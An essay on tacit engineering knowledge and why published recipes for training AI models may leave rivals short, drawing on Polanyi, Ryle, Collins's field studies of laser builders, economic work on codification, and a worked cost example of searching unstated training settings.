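# Tacit engineering knowledge and the limits of written recipes for training frontier AI models

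## What tacit knowledge is and what a training recipe contains

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through contact or practice, and that nobody has expressed, or perhaps can express, in words, formulas or diagrams. Explicit knowledge is recorded in text, figures, code or data that a stranger can copy without meeting the author. Philosophers and sociologists of science have long used the distinction to explain why laboratories struggle to repeat one another's experiments. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because many developers publish accounts of how they trained their models, while the companies with the strongest models keep most of theirs private.

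If two teams have the same paper and the same code, and one trains a better model, the difference might come from luck, better chips, or things the stronger team knows that the paper leaves out. How much of the closed companies' lead consists of such knowledge depends partly on what counts as tacit and partly on what a published recipe contains.

### How developers train a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Like any language model, it consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a program adjusts during training. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example of training because it documents a small project in unusual detail. The paper describes how a group based at Tsinghua University trained a model of about 2 billion weights, far below frontier scale, for about $6,900 of computing.

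A training recipe starts with data. Developers gather web pages, code, mathematics and text generated by other models. They remove duplicates, filter out poor material and decide in what proportions to mix the rest. A program then cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

In pretraining, the longest stage, the model predicts the next token in a text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Before starting, the team has to choose the architecture (how the model's layers connect) and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The Tsinghua group used an existing architecture with one change. It trained the model on 439 billion tokens with 24 graphics processors in the first phase, and on 960 billion tokens with 96 processors in the second.

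Later stages make this text predictor useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may draw on human ratings, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes, or it may be a program that checks whether code runs. The Tsinghua group stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so someone who followed its recipe exactly would not learn how to choose tasks and graders for reinforcement learning.

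Alongside these steps, developers evaluate intermediate versions on benchmarks and use the results to choose which variants to keep. They also have to keep the cluster running, which at frontier scale means many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips fail, and computing with fewer digits to save time introduces numerical errors. Engineers have to notice these problems and restart the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights.

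Small decisions in training can matter a lot. Luo and colleagues ran several variants of their second phase, all from the same checkpoint and the same pool of data. One variant shuffled the pool, and another ordered each source so that its better-rated material came later. They estimated that the shuffled recipe would have cost 1.65 times as much to reach the same performance as the ordered one. When they also held the learning rate steady towards the end and averaged six late checkpoints, the factor rose to 2.40. These figures rest on a curve fitted to their own small models and may not carry over to a frontier run. Still, two teams with identical data and architecture could get very different results because of a choice that takes one paragraph to describe.

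### What a recipe may contain

A training recipe is the published account of how developers made a model, and recipes vary greatly in how much they include. Luo and colleagues distinguish three levels of openness. Closed models, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, are available through hosted services, and their developers release technical reports but no weights. Anyone can download open-weight models, such as the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and run them or train them further. Their developers generally withhold the exact pretraining data, the order in which it was used and the complete state of the training run. The order of the data made a large difference in the Tsinghua experiments. Fully open models, which Luo and colleagues call open-recipe models, come with training code, configurations, checkpoints and data mixtures that others can reconstruct. Examples include OLMo,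 SmolLM and Marin.

Seger and colleagues made finer distinctions. They adopted Irene Solaiman's gradient of access, which runs from fully closed to fully open, and listed the components that a developer can release or withhold separately. Each component helps outsiders in a different way. Anyone with the weights and the architecture can run the model cheaply, but learns rather little about how to make the next one. A team with the training code but not the weights can train its own version if it has the data and the computing power. If it also has good hyperparameters, it avoids an expensive search for them.

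The least detailed recipe is a short technical report that outlines the architecture and gives some benchmark scores. Fuller recipes add the weights, then code with its configuration files, then the data or instructions for rebuilding it. The most complete also include intermediate checkpoints and full logs, which record the training run's failures and repairs. The Tsinghua group released ten versions of its weights along with data manifests, data-processing code and training code. Such a package lets others repeat what the team finally did, but it may leave out the reasons for each choice, the alternatives the team dropped, and the signs engineers used to recognize that a run was going wrong.

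Seger and colleagues call this remainder tacit knowledge and list it separately from weights, code, data and hyperparameters. They wrote the list for a debate about whether developers should release powerful models at all, so people writing on AI policy had noticed the problem by 2023. They describe tacit knowledge as information that only certain people inside the laboratories have, often very helpful for training advanced models and sometimes necessary. Their one example is a 2022 paper by Phuong and Hutter that summarises such knowledge about the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The example is odd, because whatever Phuong and Hutter could summarise in a paper could be written down. It is harder to say whether the rest could be too, and the older literature on tacit knowledge is the place to look for an answer.

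### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and may even have a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them. Switching attention to those acts disrupts the ride.

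Polanyi found the same structure in intellectual skills. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use this knowledge until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher. The teacher can point to a case, but the students must work out for themselves what makes it one, and in doing so they discover something the teacher could not tell them.

Polanyi's better-known slogan, that we can know more than we can tell, has an ambiguity that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work in the field, brings out: can we not tell it now, or not ever? Cycling shows why this matters. Polanyi himself supplied a rule for it. A rider who tilts by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius r satisfies

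r ∝ v²/α

No human rides by this formula, but a robot with faster reactions might. The sociologist Harry Collins therefore concluded that this aspect of cycling is less tacit than it seemed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* disputes this inference, since a fact about robots doesn't change how the cyclist knows what to do. The objection has philosophical force, but for a laboratory trying to catch up, it is more useful to ask, as Collins does, whether a machine can do the job from written instructions. If it can, nobody there needs to acquire the human skill.

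### Collins's five kinds and three kinds

Collins has spent much of his career watching physicists try to copy one another's apparatus. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he studied a crystal measurement that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat. He defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulas, diagrams or verbal instructions. He named five kinds of knowledge that a laboratory visit can transfer.

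Concealed knowledge is what the first laboratory prefers to keep to itself, or what a journal has no room to print. Collins thought it had little philosophical interest, since only motives and logistics prevent it from being shared. Mismatched salience arises because a new and difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, so experts do not realise they need to mention some of them and newcomers do not know what to ask. People pass on ostensive knowledge by pointing, demonstrating or feeling, where words and photographs fail. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit whose importance even the expert does not see, and a visitor picks it up without either of them noticing.

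The remaining kind is uncognised or uncognisable knowledge, such as the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's native language. People use it without knowing how, and they learn it only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. It has two names because people disagree about whether it can ever be fully explained. Some expect the physics and chemistry of the body and brain to explain all such abilities one day, while others hold that language is a social accomplishment that no account of brains could explain.

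In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it remains unwritten. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as he put it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book. It stays unwritten because someone is keeping a secret or has not realized what the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the workings of the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge lies in the practice of a community, and an individual gets it only by taking part.

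Medicine illustrates the difference between somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* describes a patient who cannot say exactly when her rash began, because she does not feel small changes in her temperature or antibodies. An instrument could record both, so this somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit. A written procedure for diagnosing rashes, however, depends on collective knowledge. The doctor must already be able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, and the patient must share her society's sense of when a rash deserves a doctor's time.

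Yao and Bell (2022), in *Tacit knowledge in water management*, applied the scheme to flood-control projects in Chinese cities and asked what has to change before one person can pass each kind of knowledge to another. Relational knowledge needs only a better explanation. Somatic knowledge also requires a physical change in the receiver, such as a learner's muscles adapting. To acquire collective knowledge, the receiver has to join the society that holds it.

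The five kinds and the three kinds overlap but don't match one to one. Collins places secrets and mismatched saliences under relational knowledge, and Yao and Bell count anything people leave unrevealed, intentionally or not, as relational. The other placements in the table are inferred from the definitions, and the examples from model training are invented.

| Kind (2001) | Illustration from model training | Place among the three kinds (2010) |
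|---|---|---|
| Concealed | A company leaves the proportions of its data mixture out of a technical report so that competitors cannot use them. | Relational |
| Mismatched salience | The authors give the learning rate to four digits and never think to mention that they reshuffled the data after every restart. | Relational |
| Ostensive | A senior engineer points at a loss curve (the plot of the model's prediction error over time) and shows a newcomer which bumps are harmless. | Relational, if a labelled collection of curves would do as well; somatic, if it takes a trained eye |
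| Unrecognised | An old script drops very short documents. The models are better for it, and nobody on the team knows. | Relational, since anyone who noticed could write it down |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | A researcher picks, out of twenty small experiments, the one that will still work at a hundred times the scale, and cannot say how. | Somatic, if a study of the researcher's judgement could explain it; collective, if it rests on the field's shared sense of a good result |

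The forgotten script shows one way that training a model differs from work at a laboratory bench. Anyone who copies the team's entire code also copies the habit, without visiting or talking to the team. Code can therefore pass on a useful practice that nobody has ever put into words, though "knowledge" may not be the right name for it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises that doubt about early laser builders, who copied a short electrical lead from working designs without knowing that its length mattered.

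Machine-learning researchers have begun to borrow Collins's three terms but have changed their meaning. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), which concerns the automatic reproduction of research papers, defines tacit knowledge as the implementation decisions that a reader cannot settle from the paper alone but can recover with the right resources. The paper calls a decision relational if the code of related papers reveals it. A decision is somatic if one has to run the program and observe the results, for example by judging from the training logs whether an implementation is correct. It is collective if one can infer it from many implementations across a community, as with standard conventions for preparing data. These categories are convenient, but the somatic one has nothing to do with the body, and the definition includes only knowledge that somebody can recover. Success in recovering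 it is therefore weak evidence about the knowledge that Collins thought nobody could write down.

Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge will resist this "as far as we can foresee". He accepts that some future science of the social might prove him wrong. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, Taber (2013) doubts Collins's account of both collective and relational knowledge. Taber argues that if people can detect the cues for appropriate behaviour in a social setting, somebody could arguably spell those cues out and program them into a machine. Taber also argues that relational knowledge is hardly tacit, because a person who knows something and keeps quiet has explicit knowledge, while the person who hasn't been told is simply ignorant of it.

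Taber seems right about relational knowledge, at least where secrets are concerned, and concealed knowledge is better kept separate from the rest. But Collins replies that relational knowledge looks and feels like every other kind to the person who lacks it, and that getting it takes contact with someone who knows. The kinds also mostly occur together. An engineer who follows a published recipe and falls short therefore cannot directly tell whether the missing piece is a secret, a detail left out by oversight, or a skill.

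### Three questions about the closed laboratories

Some differences between laboratories come from money and data rather than knowledge. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, a small model with an open recipe, would take about $719,000 of computing, which many university groups that understand the recipe cannot afford. In 2023, Seger and colleagues put the cost of a frontier run at $10 million to $100 million. Learning more would not give a team another laboratory's private data either. These resources are not fully separate from knowledge, because money for computing also pays for failed experiments, which engineers learn from.

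Computing and data aside, how much of the closed laboratories' know-how is secret, meaning that the staff could write it down but the company prefers that they don't? How much is unwritten only because nobody saw the need or noticed the habit? And how much, if any, cannot be written down?

The answers matter because each kind of knowledge spreads differently. A secret can get out through a single leak or a decision to publish. Unwritten knowledge takes work to extract, and Collins describes several ways scientists do it. Colleagues talk and visit one another until they notice what they had missed, or a better theory shows which habits mattered. Sometimes they package a delicate procedure as a "turnkey" method that a novice can operate, much as a software library can hide the difficulties of running a cluster. Knowledge that is hard to put into writing can still spread through contact within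 a community. A laboratory that wanted it would have to hire people who have it or develop the practice itself.

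## Arguments that instructions cannot be complete, and replies to them

Some philosophers and sociologists argue that every set of instructions, however long, leaves something out. On their view, even if a laboratory published everything its staff could write down about training a model, readers would still need know-how that the text did not contain. Their central argument is a regress. Following a rule takes skill in applying it. A further rule could explain how to apply the first, but that rule needs applying too, so the chain has to end in something people do without a further rule.

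### The regress of rules

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the argument its best-known form in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), which attacked the view that people act intelligently by considering true propositions and then acting on them. In his example, a good chess player tells a bad one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The bad player memorises them all but may still play badly.

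One could object that the player has learned only the words of the maxims, and would play well if he thought of the right one at the right moment. Ryle replies that a bad player is unlikely to think of it when he needs it. Even if it came to him by luck, he might not see that it suited the position, or might see this and still not know how to apply it. A maxim about when to use the other maxims would leave him with the same difficulties.

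Ryle took a cleaner version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument, A, and its conclusion, Z, but does not see that Z follows. The teacher supplies an extra proposition: if A is true, then Z is true. The pupil accepts it and still does not see. So the teacher supplies another, and the pupil's list grows:

A

A → Z

(A and (A → Z)) → Z

and so on without end. The pupil can accept every line and never draw the conclusion. What he lacks is the ability to move from statements he accepts to a new one, and no further statement will give it to him.

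The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* points out that following a recipe or a map is itself something people do well or badly and master through practice. Instructions therefore cannot explain skill in general. The explanation ends with the fact that a person has been trained to react to a sign in a certain way and now does.

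Polanyi (1966) came to a similar conclusion by considering perception. He wrote in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable," because people have to rely on tacit knowledge to understand and apply any explicit statement. Someone who puts on spectacles that swap left and right knows exactly what to correct for, but still blunders about for days. Polanyi did think instructions were useful. A person who has never seen a car can memorise a driving manual, match its pictures to the parts, and start practising at the wheel. The manual becomes more effective as the driver absorbs it, until he no longer thinks about the text.

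Collins found the same dependence in school algebra. Pupils learn to solve equations from rules such as "change side, change sign", and a teacher could say which week he taught them. But the rules don't help a pupil who does not already know how to use the symbol *x*. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, tried to list what the pupil must know. The symbol means the same in chalk, in ink or aloud, on any day of the week. Yet it can stand for any number, and for different numbers in different equations, and sometimes a capital X has its own meaning. As the list grows, it comes to resemble a catalogue of every past use of *x*, from which the pupil could not learn how to use the symbol next time. Collins concluded that all knowledge consists partly of tacit rules that "may be impossible to formulate in principle".

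Collins's conclusion goes further than Ryle's. Ryle thought that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed, as logicians did for good reasoning. He denied only that having the statement amounts to having the skill. Novices now learn the logicians' formulas by heart before finding out how to use them. If Ryle is right, a laboratory might be able to write down everything important about its methods, and a rival could then turn the text into skill by practising. Collins's conclusion implies that some of what the staff know might never be written down.

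### Philosophical objections

Philosophers still disagree about whether the regress works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version, which assumes that whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it, that this knowledge consists in knowing some proposition, and that using a proposition requires contemplating it. Contemplating is also something people do, so it requires knowing how to contemplate, which means contemplating another proposition, and so on without end, so nobody could ever act.

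Critics dispute the premises. The premise that doing something uses know-how seems to hold only for intentional acts, since a clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble but a clumsy person who trips does not. But people often use facts without intending to contemplate them, as when a driver brakes at a red light. They may not need to contemplate them at all, just as someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without putting into words that this will open the door. If people can use facts automatically, know-how could still be a kind of factual knowledge.

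*Problems with Intellectualism* defends Ryle by arguing that appealing to automatic mechanisms cannot adequately explain skilful action. Another defence, a revived version of the regress argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Weatherson, drops the requirement that the act be intentional. Applying the right maxim out of the many one knows can be intelligent even if one never decided to do it, so it too requires know-how. This returns the argument to Ryle's chess player, and it also describes fairly well an engineer who knows a hundred rules of thumb and has to apply the right one to a training run that is going wrong.

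A laboratory trying to copy a model does not need to settle whether know-how is factual knowledge, because both sides of that debate agree that a person can be told a truth about how to do something and still be unable to do it. If an instructor points to a swimmer and says, "That is a way you could swim," the listener learns a truth about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. Philosophers who regard know-how as factual knowledge often reply that the listener does not yet grasp the fact in a practical way.

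Collins liked to illustrate the regress with the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, but "go on in the same way" permits other answers, and even "add 2" could be read as appending the digit, which gives 82, then 822. Collins inferred that tacit knowledge must fill the gap between any rule and its use. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* answers with Wittgenstein's remark that a doubt can be possible without anybody having it. An explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings its readers are likely to have, not every misunderstanding a philosopher could invent.

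In *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, Turner (2013) makes the related argument that Collins's idea of knowledge held by a whole community confuses a claim about logical necessity with a factual claim about groups. The same mistake is easy to make about AI companies. Even if nobody can follow a training recipe without some background understanding, it doesn't follow that one company's staff have that understanding and another's lack it.

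### The economists' reply

Economists have mostly been interested in knowledge that people could write down but haven't, because writing it down affects whether firms can store, sell or copy what their employees know. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the subject in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. They thought their colleagues had stretched the word "tacit" to cover anything nobody had written down.

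Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes in detail how Cowan and his co-authors classify knowledge. They separate knowledge that people have already put into words, knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, and knowledge that nobody can put into words. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on what people could articulate. Their main tool is the codebook, an authorised dictionary that a group uses to interpret its messages and documents.

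Researchers in a mature field may know their codebook, such as a set of textbooks, so well that they consult it only when a dispute arises or someone's memory fails. An observer who sees no manual on the bench may wrongly conclude that the group works by tacit skill. Cowan and colleagues believe that many studies of tacit knowledge made this mistake. In other cases no codebook exists, because everyone agrees about what to do and nobody has needed one.

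Cowan and colleagues say that, for an economist, what people choose to write down depends on "the perceived costs and benefits". Writing a first codebook can be expensive, because the group must agree on concepts and a vocabulary before it can record anything. Keeping it up to date costs more, especially in a new activity whose terms are still changing. Codification is the work of turning knowledge into a form that others can use. In *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, Cowan and Foray (1997) divide this work into building models, creating a language and writing messages. They found that recent technical change had generally made codification cheaper.

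On this account, much of the knowledge in an AI company goes unwritten for practical reasons, and this could happen even if every engineer were able to explain everything they know. A careful manual on how to run training could be out of date by the time it was finished, and writing it would take engineers' time away from training the model. Secrecy is another reason. Kimble notes that making a firm's tacit knowledge explicit also makes it easier to imitate, so a company might prefer to rely on a few experienced people rather than a document that could leak.

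Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) replied to the scheme in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* They argue that any discussion of codification must separate knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill and competence (know-how). They also argue that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original character, because only part of most useful knowledge can be written down. They reject what they see as an implicit assumption that codifying is always progress.

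The objection about loss seems the most serious. Kimble gives the example of the photocopier company Xerox, which in its early knowledge-management efforts recorded how it thought its work should be done and ignored what people had learned in practice. That practical knowledge later turned out to be vital. A written procedure can therefore be accurate and still displace the practical knowledge that made the work succeed. The complaint about progress is weaker, because Cowan and colleagues acknowledged that too much codification can lock an organisation into obsolete ways of thinking.

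Kimble reports an objection by Paul Duguid, similar to Ryle's regress, that a codebook must either explain itself, which is circular, or depend on another codebook. Tsoukas (2002) goes further and argues that people cannot convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge at all and can only display it in what they do. Catinaud, in *Sur la distinction entre les connaissances explicites et les connaissances tacites*, sees no sharp break between tacit and explicit knowledge, only situations in which passing knowledge on is more or less demanding. This milder position fits the practical cases better.

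The economists set aside the knowledge that nobody can articulate, so they do not refute the regress. But they can still be right about most of what a laboratory leaves unwritten. Even if no document can be complete, one more page may save its reader a month of failed runs, and whether anybody writes that page depends largely on the time and money it takes and on the writer's motives.

### Pinch's charge against Collins

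Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, points to a tension between two of Collins's own ideas, tacit knowledge and the experimenters' regress. The regress arises when scientists disagree about whether an effect exists. A good experiment is one that gives the correct result, but they will not know the correct result until somebody has done a good experiment. Collins held that scientists get out of this circle partly by negotiating which experiments count as competent.

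Pinch calls this view constructivist and contrasts it with the realism behind Collins's account of tacit knowledge. When Collins attributes a laboratory's failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, he treats the missing ability as something real that other laboratories have. But if scientists negotiate what counts as a successful replication, the claim that a laboratory lacked the skill may be only the winning side's judgment of the losing side.

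The charge has less force where everyone accepts the same test of success. Collins chose to study a laser because it either worked or didn't. Training a model offers some such tests; for example, two teams can compare how well their models predict the same held-out text. They will find it harder to agree on whether one model is as good as another, because they have to decide which benchmarks matter and whether a high score reflects ability or practice on similar questions. A claim that open developers lack the closed laboratories' skill therefore needs a measure of success that both groups would accept.

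Outsiders also have trouble judging such claims, because a company may describe its methods as craft either because it cannot explain them or because it would rather not. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, discusses secrets, which Collins counts as tacit only relative to the people who don't know them, and points out that people can exploit the ambiguity between tacit and explicit knowledge.

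### What software changes

Most of the classic examples involve bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle or swimming. Software removes much of the need for such skills. A program breaks a task into operations that the machine can already carry out, so no further instructions are needed to explain how to do them. A novice who runs a working training script gets the same arithmetic as an expert would, apart from small numerical variations. By Collins's test of whether a machine can do the job from written instructions, a laboratory that releases its training code has made explicit much that an experimental physicist would have to demonstrate by hand.

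Still, somebody has to decide what to run, because the script runs the same way on bad data as on good. The Tsinghua group's code lets anyone repeat its ordering of the data, but it doesn't explain how to think of the next improvement. Polanyi held that no rules can account for how scientists find a good idea for starting an inquiry. Choosing training experiments looks similar, though a team with enough computing power can replace some of its good guesses with brute-force search.

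Somebody must also interpret the results. A program can raise an alarm when the prediction error jumps by more than a set amount, but a person chose that amount, and a person usually decides whether to stop the run. Like the bad chess player, an engineer may have read that some jumps are harmless and others come before a collapse, but not know which kind they are seeing.

Adaptation is perhaps the hardest part, because a rival rarely has the same machines, data and budget. Suppose a team publishes a script that it ran on 96 processors, each handling 8 stretches of text at a time, so that the model learned from 768 at every step. A second team runs the script on 64 processors, so its model learns from only 512 at every step. The second team could give each processor 12 stretches to restore the total, if memory allows. It could also accept 512 and adjust the learning rate, or accept 512 and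 change nothing. All three choices arguably follow the recipe, but the resulting models may differ. The first team never had to make this choice, so it had no reason to discuss it.

Changes of scale make this worse. A setting that helps a model with 2 billion weights may do nothing for one a hundred times larger, and the published script cannot show whether the setting will help a model that its authors never trained.

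All of these tasks could eventually be automated. Engineers already write programs that try many settings in turn or restart a failed run, and each program replaces a skill that newcomers would otherwise need. But whoever writes the program has to understand the task, and somebody then has to decide whether to trust it on a new cluster.

### Twenty unstated choices

A worked example shows how valuable this sort of judgement can be, and how little mystery it need involve. Suppose that a team publishes a recipe and leaves 20 choices unstated, each with three plausible settings. The number of possible combinations is

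3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401,

or about 3.5 billion. Nobody could try them all, even with very small models.

If the choices do not affect one another, a rival can do far better. It picks one setting for every choice and trains a baseline model. Then it changes a single choice at a time, trying the two other settings and leaving everything else alone. That takes

1 + (20 × 2) = 41 runs.

Because the effects are independent, the rival can combine the best setting for each choice and expect the best model overall.

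Assuming that the choices are independent is optimistic. If they can interact in pairs, the rival must also test all 190 pairs. Each pair adds 4 combinations in which both choices differ from the baseline, so the total rises to 801 runs.

Now suppose only three of the 20 choices matter, and someone tells the rival which three. The rival needs 7 runs if the choices are independent. If they interact, it can try every combination of the three in 27 runs. The table shows the cost of each search at $6,900 a run, which is what the Tsinghua group's small model cost, and at $10 million a run, the low end of the 2023 estimate for a frontier run.

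| What the rival tests | Runs | Cost at $6,900 a run | Cost at $10 million a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of 20 choices | about 3.5 billion | about $24 trillion | about $35,000 trillion |
| 20 choices, singly and in pairs | 801 | about $5.5 million | about $8 billion |
| 20 choices, one at a time | 41 | about $283,000 | $410 million |
| Every combination of the 3 that matter | 27 | about $186,000 | $270 million |
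| The 3 that matter, one at a time | 7 | about $48,000 | $70 million |

A modest laboratory could afford 41 small runs, and could reduce the cost further by using smaller models. At frontier scale, using the same search to tune a single model costs $410 million at the low price and $4.1 billion at the high end of the 2023 estimate, so no sensible developer would do it this way.

In practice, a team would test the choices on small models and use the best settings for the large one. This works only for choices whose effects stay the same as the model grows. The valuable knowledge is then which small experiments to trust, and a rival without it may have to learn it through an expensive failure.

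Yet the knowledge in this example would fit on one page, which would list the three settings that matter and say that the other seventeen can be ignored. If the team left it out of the recipe because they never realised that readers needed it, Collins would call this mismatched salience. If they left it out on purpose, he would call it concealment. The knowledge is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the frontier column, but that is not evidence that it cannot be written down. People make this mistake when they cite the high price of experienced engineers as proof that their knowledge cannot be put into words.

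Publishing a configuration file with all 20 settings would give a rival one combination that worked, but it would not quite solve the problem. A rival with the same machines and data could copy the file without ever learning which settings mattered. If it had to change something, though, it would not know which settings it could safely change without the results of the team's experiments, or a sentence from someone who had seen them.

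### What the regress proves about rivals

For any text, one can imagine a reader for whom it isn't enough, such as someone who can't use *x* or has never seen a computer. The regress supports that much, and the objections to it don't refute the practical point. But it doesn't follow that a particular reader will fail with every text. A competent rival already knows how to read a configuration file, restart a run and tell a training error from a benchmark score, so the recipe can leave all of this out without hindering that rival.

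The regress also cannot explain why one laboratory does better than another, because it applies to everyone, including a new employee at a closed company who reads the internal manual and a second team at the same company repeating last year's run. If it showed that outsiders could not use a full recipe, it would show that these insiders could not use one either. Explaining a difference between laboratories requires evidence that one group has some knowledge or ability the other lacks. The most direct evidence comes from cases in which competent people tried to follow the instructions and either succeeded or failed.

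## Field studies of laboratories copying a laser and a sapphire measurement

In the early 1970s Collins followed British laboratories as they tried to copy a new Canadian laser. In the late 1990s he watched physicists in Glasgow try to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals. Both sets of researchers were trained physicists who knew the theory and had most of the equipment, so a lack of general background cannot explain why they failed.

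### The laser and the seven laboratories

In a gas laser, an electric discharge feeds energy into a gas, which releases some of it as a beam. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more powerful beams by raising the gas pressure. The current needs to spread evenly through the gas, but at high pressure it tends to form a single arc. Nobody had announced a laser that worked above about half an atmosphere until early 1970, when a Canadian defence laboratory reported one that ran at full atmospheric pressure. Physicists soon called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". Collins gave the laboratories in his study false names and called the Canadian one Origin.

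The designers at Origin sent the current across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and used pulses so short that an arc had no time to form. A second version, the double-discharge laser, fired a weak discharge first to prepare the gas for the main pulse. Origin had the first version running early in 1968 and a more advanced one by that autumn, but both stayed classified for two years.

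The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for parts that any laser laboratory already had, so lack of money explains little of the difficulty of copying the laser. Someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. The double-discharge version might take several weeks, because some designs needed complicated machining.

In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news from Canada, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. Five were university departments, one was a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, and one was another government laboratory. He found them by snowball sampling, asking each laboratory for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications and searched for papers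 that cited the original ones. These checks turned up three, four and one laboratory respectively, all of which he had already found. He interviewed members of every laboratory at length and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so Pinch's worry about who judges success hardly applies to it. Collins had no such test for the early gravitational-wave detectors he studied later, because physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should be detecting anything.

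### What the literature was worth

A journal received Origin's first article in late 1969 and rejected it as not particularly interesting. Most British scientists heard about the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and the first full article appeared that June. A considerable literature followed, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. One British group, which entered the field too late for his sample, built what seemed to be an exact copy of somebody else's working laser, but it did not work. They could not find out why and gave up.

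The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins drew a diagram of the twelve main transfers of information. Four involved someone moving for a long period, through a visiting fellowship, a student placement or a spell of work at the source laboratory. The others depended on visits and telephone calls, often several, because the first attempt after a visit frequently failed. Learning from an intermediary who had never built the laser did not help. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but lacked that experience, and both failed.

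Who learned from whom also depended on existing contacts. Six of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment. One North American link existed because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. The only link that began with a letter to strangers looked fragile until student placements strengthened it.

### Why the copies failed

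In the Physics Today interview, Collins explained one failure. A TEA laser stores its energy in a large, heavy capacitor and releases it through a wire, or lead, to the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. But a long lead has a high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser depends on a sudden pulse. People who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows how the parts connect but not how far apart they should be, so a builder could follow it perfectly and still make the lead too long.

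The source laboratories did not fully understand their lasers either. A scientist at Origin told Collins that only his previous experience had let him recognise why another laboratory's laser worked. It depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought hardly mattered. Another builder had four conflicting theories of how the double-discharge laser worked. A visitor could inspect such a laser with a host who hid nothing and still miss what made it work.

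Information sometimes hindered builders by implying that a part had to be more precise than it did. One double-discharge design used electrodes with a curved shape that a set of equations described exactly. The laboratory that supplied the equations also gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one recipient found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the recipient might have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to the other laboratories, which could have told it that the shape did not need to be exact.

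Collins's *Changing Order* returns to the laser with the case of a scientist who had built a working one and wanted a second like it. He struggled to make the copy, even though nobody was hiding anything from him and he could inspect the original whenever he liked. His trouble is good evidence that some of what he needed to know was unknown to everyone, since he had built a working laser without learning which of its features made it work.

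### Secrecy among the laser builders

Laboratories also deliberately withheld some of what they knew. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Builders described early articles as claims to priority, and some thought the articles would mislead readers more than help them. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Hosts showed visitors only part of the apparatus, or answered every question but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask left without the information they needed.

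The university laboratories were competing, or felt that they were, and some feared that a larger laboratory would take their ideas and move faster. Eight of the 21 pairs among the seven laboratories did not know of each other's work on the laser. Collins gave them the missing names, but no new contacts followed. Grimbledon, however, helped nearly everyone, apparently because it was so far ahead that it had nothing to fear from the universities.

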